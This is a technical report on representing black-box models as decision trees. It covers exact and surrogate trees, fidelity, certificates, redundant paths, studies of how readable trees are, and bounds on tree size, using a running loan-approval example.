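# Decision trees as representations of black-box models, and how to use them without building them in full

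## Representing a black-box model as a decision tree

A decision tree reaches an output through a sequence of simple tests, like a flow chart. Each test checks one property of the input, and the result determines which test comes next. Because people can follow these tests, researchers in explainable machine learning have used decision trees since the 1990s to describe models that nobody can read directly. They run the model on many inputs and build a tree that gives the same or nearly the same outputs.

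For a small model, the tree can be a complete description that fits on a page. For most complex models, the full tree is too large to build, but each output still depends on only one path through it, which may be short.

### Black-box models and queries

A black-box model can be run on chosen inputs, but its inner workings are unknown or unreadable. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, says a model can be a black box because its function is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret. A large neural network is too complicated even for the engineers who trained it to understand. COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, is a commercial product whose owner keeps its workings secret.

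A query is one run of the model on a chosen input. It returns an output but does not show how the model produced it. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, point out that some investigators can query a model at will, while others have only a fixed file of past decisions. This makes a large difference when building a tree, because past decisions cover only the combinations of properties that happened to occur, while an investigator who can query the model can try any combination the tree needs.

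Outsiders can often only query a model, and the number of queries may be limited. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes outside assessment of AI companies, sets an auditor's minimum access as querying the system through an interface with permissive rate limits. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, report that companies resist giving more, citing trade secrets and privacy. They treat the number of queries as a separate resource from access to the model's internals. In one of their experiments, on small classifiers with five input properties, the simulated auditor had between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate.

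In this report, a query is always a run of the model, and a question inside a tree is a test. Many authors in the technical literature also use "query" for a question inside the tree. *A query-optimal algorithm for finding counterfactuals* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022) uses the word both ways and distinguishes the two meanings in a footnote.

### A loan model and its tree

Suppose a lender runs three checks on every applicant, and a model approves the loan when the applicant passes at least two. The results of the checks are the model's features, the separate properties that make up an input. An instance is one input, here one applicant's three results. If we write 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the instance 110 represents an applicant who passes checks 1 and 2 and fails check 3.

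There are only eight possible instances, so eight queries are enough to find the model's output on every one. The model approves 110, 101, 011 and 111 and declines the other four. The following tree gives the same output as the model on all eight.

```
Check 1?
├── pass: Check 2?
│         ├── pass: APPROVE
│         └── fail: Check 3?
│                   ├── pass: APPROVE
│                   └── fail: DECLINE
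└── fail: Check 2?
          ├── pass: Check 3?
          │         ├── pass: APPROVE
          │         └── fail: DECLINE
          └── fail: DECLINE
```

Every test and output in the drawing is a node, and the node at the top is the root. Nodes that hold a test are internal nodes, and nodes that hold an output are leaves. A path is the series of tests and answers that leads an instance from the root to a leaf.

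Instance 110 passes checks 1 and 2 and reaches "approve" after two tests, without needing check 3. Instance 101 passes check 1 but fails check 2, so check 3 decides the outcome. The applicant passes it and gets the loan after three tests. As Guidotti and colleagues note, either path can be rewritten as an if-then rule. The rule for 101 is "if check 1 passes and check 2 fails and check 3 passes, then approve."

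The tree's depth, the number of tests on its longest path, is 3. Its size, the number of leaves, is 6. Four of the eight instances reach a leaf after two tests and the other four after three, an average of 2.5.

Real features are rarely binary, so a path might compare income with one threshold and later compare it with another. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, discuss a published tree for predicting reoffending in which some paths test the number of prior offences more than once. They state that in a proper tree, every instance must fit exactly one path and every path must fit at least one instance. They cite tree-building software that violates the second condition by producing paths that no instance could follow.

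### What remains after each test

The tree stops early for some applicants because the model's output can become constant once a few features are known. A subfunction is what remains of the model after the features tested so far are fixed to their observed values. At the root nothing is fixed, so the subfunction is the whole model, which here is the rule "at least two of three". After check 1, the rule becomes "at least one of checks 2 and 3" if the check passed, or "both of checks 2 and 3" if it failed. If checks 1 and 2 both pass, the subfunction approves the applicant regardless of check 3, so it is constant and the path can end in a leaf.

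To build a tree from any model with a finite number of possible inputs, an investigator chooses a feature, fixes it to each of its values in turn, and repeats the process on each resulting subfunction until all of them are constant. The process always ends, since at worst it fixes every feature. But to be certain from queries alone that a subfunction is constant, an investigator who knows nothing else about the model may have to try every combination of values for the features not yet fixed.

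The choice of feature at each node also affects the tree's size. In the loan model, the three checks are interchangeable, so any order of testing gives six leaves. A different model might output the result of check 2 when check 1 passes and the result of check 3 when check 1 fails. Its smallest tree has four leaves and depth 2 with check 1 at the root, but six leaves and depth 3 with check 2 at the root. The same model can have many trees, some much larger than others.

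### Exact trees and surrogate trees

The loan tree is an exact tree, meaning it gives the same output as the model on every input. A surrogate tree approximates the model and may give a different output on some inputs. Authors use these terms differently. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), for example, classifies exact trees as "faithful surrogates". It also describes an intermediate kind, which must match the model only on inputs that could plausibly occur.

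The measure of a surrogate is its fidelity, the share of inputs, under a stated distribution, on which the surrogate T and the model f agree:

fidelity = Pr[T(x) = f(x)], with x drawn from the stated distribution.

The smallest useful surrogate for the loan model is a single test that approves whenever check 1 passes. It disagrees with the model on 100, which the model declines, and 011, which the model approves. If all eight instances are equally likely, its fidelity is 6/8, or 75%. If applicants instead pass each check independently with probability 0.9, those two instances have a combined probability of only 9%, so the same tree's fidelity rises to 91%.

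Fidelity at a single leaf can be much lower than the overall 91%. The surrogate declines every applicant who fails check 1, but the model approves the 81% of them who pass the other two checks, so fidelity at that leaf is 19%. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) also defines fidelity for each leaf, as the estimated probability that the black box gives the output written there. For a person who receives one path as an explanation, the fidelity of that path's leaf is more informative than the overall figure.

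The stated distribution is therefore part of the claim. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) adds that the distribution used to judge agreement can differ from the one used to fit the surrogate. When the outputs are probabilities, the paper uses the average squared difference between the surrogate's and the model's outputs instead of counting agreements.

Fidelity also differs from accuracy, which compares outputs with the truth. If the two-of-three rule predicts repayment poorly, a tree that reproduces it exactly has 100% fidelity and predicts repayment just as poorly. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found surrogates that closely matched a neural network but lost the network's predictive advantage over simpler models. Several of these surrogates did worse than linear models trained directly on the data.

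Rudin objects to surrogates altogether. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the person relying on it may not know which cases it gets wrong. A surrogate can also use features that the model doesn't. In Rudin's example, a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate could reproduce most of the model's outputs with a rule about race. An exact tree avoids this error because it has to match the model on every combination of features, including those missing from the data. But it matches only the model's outputs, and the model may compute them in a way that looks nothing like a series of tests.

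Rudin also argues that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, so the original would no longer be needed. This is true of the loan model, which the six-leaf tree can replace. But the argument depends on the faithful explanation being readable. An exact tree with a trillion leaves matches the model in every output but is too large for anyone to read in full.

### Certificates

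A path in an exact tree gives the model's output for every instance that shares the feature values tested along it. Instance 110 reaches its leaf after checks 1 and 2, so every applicant who passes both gets the loan, whatever check 3 shows. A set of an instance's feature values that fixes the model's output regardless of the other features is a certificate. Some papers call it a "sufficient reason" or "abductive explanation", usually when no feature can be dropped from it.

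Every path in an exact tree supplies a certificate, though not always a short one. The path of 101 contains three tests, but passing checks 1 and 3 already guarantees approval. The failed check 2 is on the path only because the tree tests it before check 3. An applicant who reads the path as a list of reasons would wrongly count check 2 as one of them.

Certificates can also be approximate. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, define an ε-error certificate as a set C of features for which

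Pr[f(y) ≠ f(x) | y agrees with x on C] ≤ ε,

where x is the instance under explanation and y is a random instance. For 110, the pass on check 1 is not a certificate by itself. With the other two checks drawn as fair coin flips, the output changes only if both fail, which has probability 1/4, so the pass on check 1 is a 0.25-error certificate. This is also the most that the one-test surrogate can offer applicant 110. A path in a surrogate tree guarantees the surrogate's output; what it implies about the model needs a separate check.

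### Short paths in very large trees

If each test has two possible answers, each additional level can double the number of leaves, so a tree of depth k has at most 2^k leaves. Ten levels allow 1,024 leaves, twenty allow about a million, and forty allow about 1.1 trillion. Querying the model once for each leaf of a complete tree of depth 40, at a thousand queries a second, would take about 35 years, although any single instance goes through only 40 tests.

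A deep tree can be small. A model that approves only applicants who pass all of 40 checks has an exact tree of depth 40 with 41 leaves, because every failure ends the path. How fast the leaves multiply with depth depends on the model, but Blanc, Koch and colleagues consider the full tree intractably large for most complex models. A tree of depth 40 can have about a trillion leaves, while each path through it has at most 40 tests, which is the reason for looking at paths separately from trees.

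Following even a short path can take a lot of computation if the tree hasn't been built, because the investigator has to determine each test, starting at the root, by querying the model. In their work on certificates, Blanc and colleagues showed that with procedures of this kind, which they call implicit decision trees, the computation needed to find an explanation can grow with the depth of the tree instead of its size.

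Someone who has to explain a black-box model must therefore first decide whether a tree would help. Readers can understand tests on income or prior offences, but they learn very little from a test on the brightness of one pixel in a photograph. Rudin would add that whoever controls the model should consider training a readable one instead.

If a tree would help, the next step is to estimate roughly how large it would be, preferably before using queries to build it, and then to choose between converting the model exactly, approximating it, and computing only part of the tree. Exact conversion suits small trees, but Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021) note in *Properly learning decision trees in almost polynomial time* that finding even an approximately smallest exact tree is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case. They therefore let their trees err on a small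 fraction of inputs. A partial computation might cover the top few levels, the branch below one node, or the path of a single instance. An applicant who wants to know why the lender refused one loan may need only the path for that application. A regulator asking how the lender treats applicants in general will need more of the tree, or a surrogate whose fidelity has been measured on those applicants.

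## Judging whether a tree will be readable

Whether a decision tree is easy to read depends on the tree and on what its reader needs from it. Trees have long had a reputation for being readable. The statistician Leo Breiman, who helped develop the standard methods for growing them, wrote that "On interpretability, trees rate an A+". *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) quotes this remark and disputes it.

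### The case for trees

A reader can work through a tree by hand. Each step usually compares one value with a threshold or looks up one answer, and the reader only has to remember their current position. The path gives the reasons for the decision, joined by "and". For example, the lender approves the loan because the applicant passed check 1 and check 2.

The reader can also ignore everything off the path. Blanc and colleagues suggest that this may be the most fundamental reason trees are interpretable, and they contrast it with a polynomial, where every term matters for every instance. The loan model shows the difference. If +1 stands for a pass or an approval and −1 for a fail or a refusal, the rule "at least two of three" becomes

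f(x) = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

The terms for instance 110 are ½, ½, −½ and ½, which add up to 1, meaning approval. Each term always adds or subtracts half a point, so the reader can't skip any of them. The tree uses two tests for the same applicant.

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton distinguished simulating a whole model from understanding its parts. A person can simulate a model if they can work through its entire computation in a reasonable time, and can understand its parts if each input and each step has an intuitive meaning. A tree can meet one of these standards and fail the other. If a tree has ten thousand leaves and a plain test at every node, each part makes sense but nobody can work through the whole. Anyone can work through a tree with four leaves, but if it tests anonymous scores, they won't know what the tests mean.

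Lipton also pointed out that simulation has two versions for a tree: reading the whole tree, or following the path of one input.

### What user studies found

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared the three formats on business students who had never used any of them. It recorded the students' speed, accuracy and confidence as they classified instances, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent. According to *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016), the best results came from decision tables in which each instance matches exactly one entry, rather than from trees. Larger models also lowered both accuracy and confidence, according to the summary in *Succinct Explanations with Cascading Decision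 Trees* (Zhang, Santolucito and Piskac, 2020). Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) asked 50 students which of two models they found easier to understand, and trees did better than rules.

Piltaver and colleagues studied what makes one tree harder to read than another. Their survey had 98 questions and 69 respondents, of whom 52 completed it: 26 students, 19 data-mining experts and 7 other IT specialists. The trees had between 3 and 11 leaves and sorted animals into classes such as mammal and bird, so that everyone would understand the subject matter. Four of the survey's tasks had right and wrong answers.

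| Task | Mean time per answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 17.8 s | 97.6% |
| Say which of its values would have to change, or stay the same, for it to fall in another class | 27.3 s | 87.7% |
| Check a statement against the tree | 15.9 s | 96.0% |
| Find the unusual property of a few members of a class | 25.9 s | 72.8% |

How quickly respondents answered a question depended most on the depth of the deepest leaf they had to reach. In the classification task, a deeper leaf significantly increased the time in 13 of 18 comparisons and the rated difficulty in 16 of 18, but it did not reduce accuracy. Additional leaves elsewhere in the tree had a weaker effect.

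When respondents rated entire trees, however, the average difficulty rating across 11 trees correlated more strongly with the number of leaves (0.97) than with depth (0.57). This fits Lipton's point about the two versions of simulation: path length matters most to someone looking up one decision, and the number of leaves matters most to someone trying to understand the whole model. But the trees were few and small, and the researchers warn against extending the correlation to large ones.

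They also proposed measures of readability that take into account which leaves people will actually use. One is the weighted sum of leaf depths,

c = Σ wₗ dₗ,

where dₗ is the depth of leaf l and wₗ is a weight chosen by the user. If the weight is the share of instances that reach the leaf, c is the average number of tests per instance, which is 2.5 for the loan tree when all eight instances are equally likely. Weighting by importance instead would favour a tree that keeps the paths to refusals short, for example. On either version, a tree can have some deep leaves and still be convenient, provided that few readers need them.

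Experience helped little on easy tasks but a lot on hard ones. Experts classified 99% of the animals correctly. When searching for unusual properties, experts were right 89% of the time and students 64%. An auditor checking a tree for odd treatment of a small group is doing a similar search, and people who can follow a path perfectly well may still miss it.

In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017), the researchers extracted surrogate trees from black-box models, including a random forest (a large collection of trees that vote) that predicted patients' risk of diabetes. They showed 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning a surrogate tree with 31 nodes and a shorter rule list, a sequence of if-then rules in which each rule applies only if all the earlier ones have failed. The students answered five questions about each and did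 better with the tree, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.02).

Much of the trouble with the rule list came from its "else" structure. One question required students to see that only the first three rules mattered for patients taking arthritis medication. Only 65% answered correctly, compared with 91% on the matching question about the tree. Bastani, Bastani and Kim's *Interpreting Predictive Models for Human-in-the-Loop Analytics*, which gives a longer account, reports that many students kept applying rules further down the list. In a tree, the branches that no longer apply are visibly separate from the one being followed.

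The same students saw no significant advantage in a second comparison, between a 15-node tree and a set of rules for balancing a pole on a cart. The researchers say the diabetes result comes from one dataset and a highly specialised group of people.

*ReShap* (2026) showed 50 participants situations from the video game Ms. Pac-Man together with a decision tree, and asked them to work out which move the tree would choose. It recorded their accuracy, response time and trust. Because everyone used the same tree, the study can measure how well people follow it, but not whether another format would have worked better for them.

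None of these tasks required the participants to learn anything about the world, which is often why people want a readable model. Bastani and colleagues therefore also showed the diabetes tree to three physicians. In one branch, which covered patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree classified most patients as high risk but those with a nail infection or abdominal pain as low risk. The physicians knew of no medical reason for this. One suggested that patients with such diagnoses had at least seen a doctor recently, who might have recommended measures against diabetes. The records were consistent with that idea, since patients in this group with no previous visit had a higher risk than those with one. A hospital that used the model to target prevention would have missed some of the people who needed it. A standard ranking of the forest's most influential features would not have revealed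 the problem, because none of the features in that branch were among the top 40.

### Tests that make no difference

A reader can follow a path correctly and still misunderstand the reasons for the output. For example, the path of instance 101 in the loan tree includes an unnecessary test of check 2. That tree has six paths, and the four with three tests all have this defect. Izza and colleagues call a path redundant if some of its features can be removed and the rest still guarantee the output. They found redundant paths in most of the trees they examined, including textbook examples. Even algorithms that search for the best possible small tree produced them. In the optimal sparse trees shown in earlier papers, between 55% and 75% of the paths were redundant, and one path tested five features when two were enough. In some trees for more complex datasets, the unnecessary features outnumbered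 the necessary ones by more than seven to one.

These figures count paths, and a redundant path might apply to very few instances. Izza and colleagues (2020) also measured how much of the space of possible inputs redundant paths cover, and in some trees it was as much as 98%. Real inputs are not spread evenly over that space, so the share of people who would receive a redundant explanation could be higher or lower.

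A better tree-building method can't always remove the problem. For the earlier model, which approves only applicants who pass all 40 checks, one path contains all 40 tests whatever their order, and it ends in a refusal at the last one. An applicant on that path passed 39 checks and failed one, and that failure alone fully explains the refusal. Izza and colleagues prove a similar result for a model that gives a positive output if any of m features is present. Every exact tree for it, including the smallest, has a path with m tests for an instance that a single feature explains.

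They also show that a tree has no redundancy only if every path is a certificate from which nothing can be removed. Few functions have such a tree, so it is safer to assume that any given tree contains redundant paths.

How much the extra tests matter depends on the use. Someone who only wants to reproduce the output loses a little time on them. Izza and colleagues point out that an unnecessary condition may distract a physician from the symptoms that decided the diagnosis. The extra conditions may also reflect the choice of tree more than the model, because a different tree for the same model could test the features in another order.

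### Trimming a path

Once the tree exists, removing the redundant tests from a path is quick. The method starts from the leaves that give a different output. For each of them, it lists the features on which the two paths disagree. The path of 101 ends in approval, and the tree has three leaves that decline:

- pass 1, fail 2, fail 3 disagrees with the path on check 3;
- fail 1, pass 2, fail 3 disagrees on checks 1, 2 and 3;
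- fail 1, fail 2 disagrees on check 1.

To rule out a leaf, an explanation has to keep at least one feature from that leaf's list. Here it must keep check 3 to rule out the first leaf and check 1 to rule out the last. Those two checks also rule out the middle leaf, so the explanation can drop check 2.

In general, the procedure starts with all the features on the path and tries removing them one at a time. It leaves a feature out if every list still contains at least one remaining feature, and otherwise puts it back. The result is subset-minimal, meaning that removing any other feature would lose the guarantee. Izza and colleagues give versions that avoid writing out the lists, and their running time grows at most in proportion to the size of the tree times the number of features. In their experiments the time was negligible. The procedure uses only information in the tree, so it needs no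 queries, but a trimmed path from a surrogate tree is therefore a certificate only for the surrogate.

A subset-minimal explanation isn't necessarily the shortest one. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a guarantor or passes all of nine checks, and an applicant has a guarantor and passes all nine. If the procedure starts from all ten features and removes the guarantor first, it ends with the nine checks, none of which can be removed. If it removes the checks first, it ends with the guarantor alone. Starting from the features on a tree path can rule out the shorter explanation. If the tree tests the nine checks first, this applicant's path doesn't include the guarantor.

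The shortest explanation is the smallest set of features that includes at least one from every list. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) reports that finding this set is NP-hard even when the tree is fully known. General-purpose solvers can search for it, but they aren't guaranteed to finish quickly on a large tree.

Even a trimmed explanation may contain more conditions than a person can keep in mind, so Izza and colleagues also allow explanations that hold with high probability (the ε-error certificates described earlier). In their example, an instance's path tests three features, two of which guarantee the output. One of those two is enough by itself in 15 cases out of 16, so a reader who accepts an error of 1/16 needs only one condition. For a known tree, this probability can be calculated by counting instead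 of estimated by sampling. Multiplying the number of values each feature may take along a path gives a count for that path, and the probability is the sum of the counts for paths with the same output divided by the sum for all paths. This assumes that the features are independent and all their values are equally likely, which is seldom true of real applicants.

Zhang and colleagues shorten explanations by changing the model itself. They replace one deep tree with a sequence of shallow ones, each trained to recognise some of the positive cases. An instance that one tree doesn't recognise goes on to the next. The explanation for a positive output is only the path in the tree that recognised the instance. The earlier trees can be left out because they could only have given the same output. This method cut the length of explanations for positive outputs by more than 40% compared with ordinary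 trees. A negative output means that no tree recognised the instance, and it has no comparably short explanation. If refused applicants are the ones who will ask why, a lender using this method would have to treat refusals as the positive cases.

### Features the reader understands

All of this assumes that the reader knows what each test is about. Piltaver and colleagues asked respondents to compare a small tree with a copy whose labels were meaningless. On a scale from −3 to 3, the preference for meaningful labels averaged 1.54, while the preference for a tree with 4 leaves over one with 10 averaged 1.92. Respondents therefore disliked losing the labels nearly as much as they disliked the larger tree.

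Tests that combine several features are usually harder to understand. Zhang and colleagues consider this a drawback of trees that check several features at one node. It is a serious problem for trees derived from neural networks, where each test typically compares a weighted sum of many inputs with a threshold. But some combinations are easy to understand. In an example from State and colleagues, a cup of water is in a heated room, and the test adds the room's temperature to the heater's contribution and checks whether the total is between 0 and 100 degrees. That sum is itself a temperature, whereas 0.7 times a person's age plus 0.2 times their income doesn't measure anything.

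A familiar label can also mislead. In Bastani and colleagues' data, several billing codes referred to high cholesterol. One healthcare provider recorded one of these codes for 30% of its patients and a related code for 2%, while another provider used the two about equally often. A test labelled "high cholesterol" therefore selected different groups of patients depending on the provider. To interpret such a test, readers need to know how providers used the codes as well as what the label means.

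### Before choosing a tree

The remaining condition is size, and the evidence on it is limited. The largest tree in the survey by Piltaver and colleagues had 11 leaves, and the diabetes tree had 16 (31 nodes in total). These studies give no reason to expect that people can understand a whole tree with hundreds of leaves, although they may still be able to follow a path through it. Someone considering a tree can start with the following questions.

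- **What does the reader have to do?** If they only need to check one decision, estimate the length of a typical path. If they have to understand the model as a whole, estimate the number of leaves. If they have to discover unusual cases, plan for an expert reader or a computer search.
- **Can the reader explain every test in their own words?** If not, look for features at a higher level, or use another kind of explanation.
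- **Will anyone take the path as a list of reasons?** If so, trim it first, and say whether the trimmed version is a guarantee or only holds with a stated probability.
- **Would a table be easier?** For a model with a handful of features, it may well be, especially for people who have never seen a decision tree.
- **Have any intended readers tried it?** A few instances with known outputs are enough to find out whether they can follow a path. It takes harder questions to find out whether they understand the tree.

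A sketch of the tree or a small example is enough to answer most of these questions. The number of leaves is harder to guess, because trees for two models with the same features can differ greatly in size.

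## Estimating how large the tree must be

An exact tree for a model with n binary features never needs more than 2^n leaves, because no path needs more than n tests. The smallest exact tree can have far fewer, depending on what the model computes. For example, three models that use the same 21 yes/no features can have smallest exact trees of 22, 705,432 and 2,097,152 leaves. A short argument is often enough to find the smallest size before building the tree.

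### Instances that can't share a leaf

Suppose two instances, x and y, reach the same leaf of an exact tree. They must have the same value for every feature tested on the path, since a test on which they differed would have sent them down different branches. Any mixture of the two, meaning an instance that takes each feature value from either x or y, therefore reaches the same leaf and gets the same output.

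So if some mixture of x and y gets a different output from x, no exact tree can put x and y in the same leaf. If this holds for every pair in a set of instances, each instance needs its own leaf, so the tree has at least as many leaves as the set has instances.

The parity model, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its features are 1, is the extreme case. A hallway light with several switches works this way, because flipping any one switch changes the result. If a path left out a feature, two instances that differ only in that feature would reach the same leaf, although the model gives them different outputs. Every path must therefore test all n features, so the tree has exactly 2^n leaves. With 20 features, it has 1,048,576 leaves regardless of the order of the tests.

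Majority is slightly more forgiving. Let the model approve when more than half of n checks pass, with n odd, and write k = (n+1)/2 for the number of passes it requires. Consider the instances with exactly k passes. Each one's path must test all k of them, because turning an untested pass into a fail would leave k − 1 passes and a refusal in an approving leaf. Two different instances of this kind can't share a leaf, since they would have to pass the same k checks and would then be identical. There are C(n,k) ways to choose k checks out of n, so the tree has at least C(n,k) approving leaves. The same argument with exactly k fails gives C(n,k) refusing leaves, and the total is at least

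2 · C(n, (n+1)/2).

A tree that tests the checks in order and stops as soon as k have passed or k have failed has exactly this many leaves. This is because counting the untested checks at an approving leaf as fails gives an instance with exactly k passes, and each approving leaf gives a different instance. For the three-check loan model, the formula gives 2 · 3 = 6 leaves, as before.

| Binary features | Approve if all pass | Approve if most pass | Parity |
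|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 5 | 6 | 20 | 32 |
| 21 | 22 | 705,432 | 2,097,152 |
| 51 | 52 | about 5 × 10^14 | about 2.3 × 10^15 |

If all instances are equally likely, stopping early in the 51-check majority tree only shortens the average path to about 46 checks.

Most conceivable models need large trees, like parity and unlike the "all pass" rule. Counting all shapes and all choices of features and outputs, there are fewer than (8n)^s trees with s leaves over n binary features, but there are 2^(2^n) different functions of those features. For n = 20, trees with up to 143,000 leaves can represent only a tiny fraction of the functions. Trained models are not chosen at random from these functions, so this count does not estimate how large their trees are, but it does mean that there must be some special reason when a model has a small tree.

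Handling missing values can make a tree even larger. *Hazard-free Decision Trees* (2025) studies trees that must give the right output whenever the known features determine it, even if others are missing. If the ordinary tree needs s leaves, one that meets this requirement needs between 2s − 1 and 2^s − 1. For the six-leaf loan tree, that means between 11 and 63 leaves.

### A short rule with a huge tree

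A model that fits on one page can still have a decision tree too large to read. Suppose a lender has m separate pairs of conditions, such as a high salary and a permanent contract, or a house and no mortgage, and approves any applicant who meets both conditions in at least one pair. The rule takes m lines to write down and uses 2m features.

Take the applicants who fail exactly one condition in every pair. Each pair has two conditions that could be the one failed, so there are 2^m such applicants, and the lender refuses them all. Any two of them, x and y, meet different conditions in at least one pair. Taking each condition in that pair from the applicant who meets it gives a mixture that meets both, and the lender approves it. So x and y can't share a leaf, and every exact tree has at least 2^m leaves.

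The obvious tree works through the pairs in turn. If the first condition of a pair fails, it goes on to the next pair. If that condition holds, it tests the second one, and then either approves or goes on to the next pair. Each pair therefore requires two copies of the tree for the remaining pairs, plus one approving leaf:

L(m) = 2 · L(m−1) + 1, with L(0) = 1, so L(m) = 2^(m+1) − 1.

With 25 pairs this is 67,108,863 leaves, and the lower bound is 33,554,432. A cleverer arrangement could at best halve the tree.

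The tree is large because it repeats tests. Pair 25 appears once in the written rule, but the tree has to test it again for every combination of ways the first 24 pairs can fail. Sieling (2002), in *Minimization of Decision Trees is Hard to Approximate*, mentions a related format, the binary decision diagram, in which different branches may lead into the same node. A diagram for the 25 pairs needs only 50 test nodes. Converting a tree into rules never causes this growth, because a tree with s leaves gives at most s if-then rules. If the tree is enormous, it is therefore worth checking whether a rule list or a diagram would be small.

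An applicant's path through a huge tree can still be short. If each condition holds for half of the applicants, independently of the other conditions, applicants in the 67-million-leaf tree reach an output after about six tests on average.

### Estimating size from queries

These proofs require knowing the rule, but an investigator who can only query the model can still apply the mixture argument to particular instances. Finding 101 instances such that every pair has a mixture with a different output proves that an exact tree needs more than 100 leaves. This means checking 5,050 pairs, each of which takes one query if the investigator guesses the right mixture and more if not. Failing to find such a set does not prove that 100 leaves are enough.

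A cheaper estimate starts from individual features. Call a feature decisive for an instance if changing that feature alone changes the output. The instance's path must test every decisive feature, since otherwise the changed and unchanged versions would reach the same leaf. The average number of decisive features is therefore a lower bound on the average path length. When all binary instances are equally likely, a tree with s leaves has an average path of at most log₂ s tests, which gives

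s ≥ 2^(average number of decisive features).

Counting the decisive features of one instance takes d + 1 queries for a model with d features, one for the instance itself and one for each feature changed on its own. If a model has 100 features and an average of 12 are decisive, its tree needs at least 2^12 = 4,096 leaves. Estimating that average fairly well would take a few hundred random instances, or tens of thousands of queries.

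For parity this bound is exact, because all n features are always decisive. For the majority of 51 checks it is very weak, because most instances aren't close to a tie and only about 5.7 features are decisive on average. The bound is then 53 leaves, while the smallest exact tree has about 5 × 10^14. A low count of decisive features therefore doesn't show that a small exact tree exists, although a high count does rule one out.

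### What certificates say about depth

Certificates give bounds on the tree's depth. Find the smallest certificate for each instance, and let C be the size of the largest of these. This number is the model's certificate complexity. Buhrman and de Wolf, in *Complexity Measures and Decision Tree Complexity*, survey its relation to tree depth along with several similar measures. For a model with two possible outputs, the smallest possible depth D of an exact tree satisfies

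C ≤ D ≤ C².

The lower bound holds because every path in an exact tree is a certificate. Some instance has no certificate with fewer than C features, so its path must contain at least C tests.

For the upper bound, note that a certificate for approval and a certificate for refusal must always disagree on some feature. Otherwise a single instance could contain both, and the model would have to approve and refuse it at once. This suggests a way to build the tree:

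1. Choose a certificate for approval that is consistent with the answers so far, and test all of its features that are still untested. There are at most C.
2. Each refusal certificate that is also consistent with the earlier answers disagrees with the chosen certificate on some feature. That feature can't be one of those tested earlier, because both certificates match the answers there. So this round has tested at least one new feature from every remaining refusal certificate.
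3. Repeat until the output is certain. A refusal certificate has at most C features and loses at least one untested feature per round, so C rounds are enough.

With C rounds of at most C tests each, no path is longer than C² tests. The same reasoning gives a tighter limit: the size of the largest certificate needed for approval times the size of the largest needed for refusal. In the paired rule, two met conditions certify an approval, and 25 failed conditions, one per pair, certify a refusal. The limit is therefore 2 × 25 = 50, which equals the depth of the obvious tree.

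The number of tests can reach the square of the number of features needed to certify an output. Suppose a model approves when all seven conditions hold in at least one of seven groups. Seven features are enough to certify any output, either all the conditions in one group for an approval or one failed condition from each group for a rejection. But if the only condition that fails in each group is the one the tree tests last, the tree must test all 49 before it can determine the output.

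The upper bound is most informative when a model has many features but short certificates. If five features are enough to certify any output of a model with 1,000 features, some exact tree has a depth of at most 25. For the majority of 51 checks, C is 26 and C² is 676, which is a weaker bound than the number of features, 51.

A tree of depth D can have anywhere from D + 1 to 2^D leaves, so depth alone doesn't determine size. An investigator also can't usually establish C from queries, since confirming even one exact certificate can take too many queries. Blanc and colleagues point out that a single feature can be a 0.01-error certificate for an instance whose only exact certificate contains all its features. For trees that may make some errors, Smyth's theorem similarly relates depth to average certificate size.

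### How much a few errors can save

Suppose a model approves whenever check 1 passes, except that when ten warning flags are all raised, a software fault makes it return the parity of 20 binary account codes instead. An exact tree must contain a full parity tree for the exceptional case, so it has more than a million leaves. If each flag is raised half the time, independently, the exception applies to one instance in 1,024. A two-leaf tree that tests only check 1 gives the wrong output for half of those instances, so its fidelity is about 99.95%.

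All of its errors fall on the applicants with ten flags, for whom it is no better than a coin toss. The paired rule is a starker example. If each condition holds half the time, 99.9% of applicants meet both conditions in at least one of the 25 pairs. A tree with one leaf, marked "approve", therefore has 99.9% fidelity but never refuses anyone. When a huge tree shrinks to almost nothing, the first thing to check is which instances the smaller tree gets wrong.

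Parity doesn't shrink in this way. At any leaf whose path leaves a feature untested, exactly half of the instances have an odd number of 1s, so whatever output the leaf gives is wrong half the time. Only leaves at full depth do better, and each of them covers a single instance. If all instances are equally likely, a tree with error ε therefore needs at least

(1 − 2ε) · 2^n

leaves. For 20 features and 90% fidelity, that is still 838,861 leaves out of 1,048,576.

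Majority lies somewhere in between. One way to simplify the 51-check model is to take the majority of the first 25 checks and ignore the rest. This reduces the tree from about 5 × 10^14 leaves to 10,400,600, which is still too many to read, and its fidelity is only 75%. Other approximations may do better.

A measurement of the model can show in advance that errors won't help enough. Noise sensitivity, written NS_p, is the probability that the output changes when each feature is independently redrawn with probability p. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2022), in *Reconstructing Decision Trees*, prove that if some tree with s leaves has error ε, then

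NS_p(f) ≤ p · log₂ s + 2ε,

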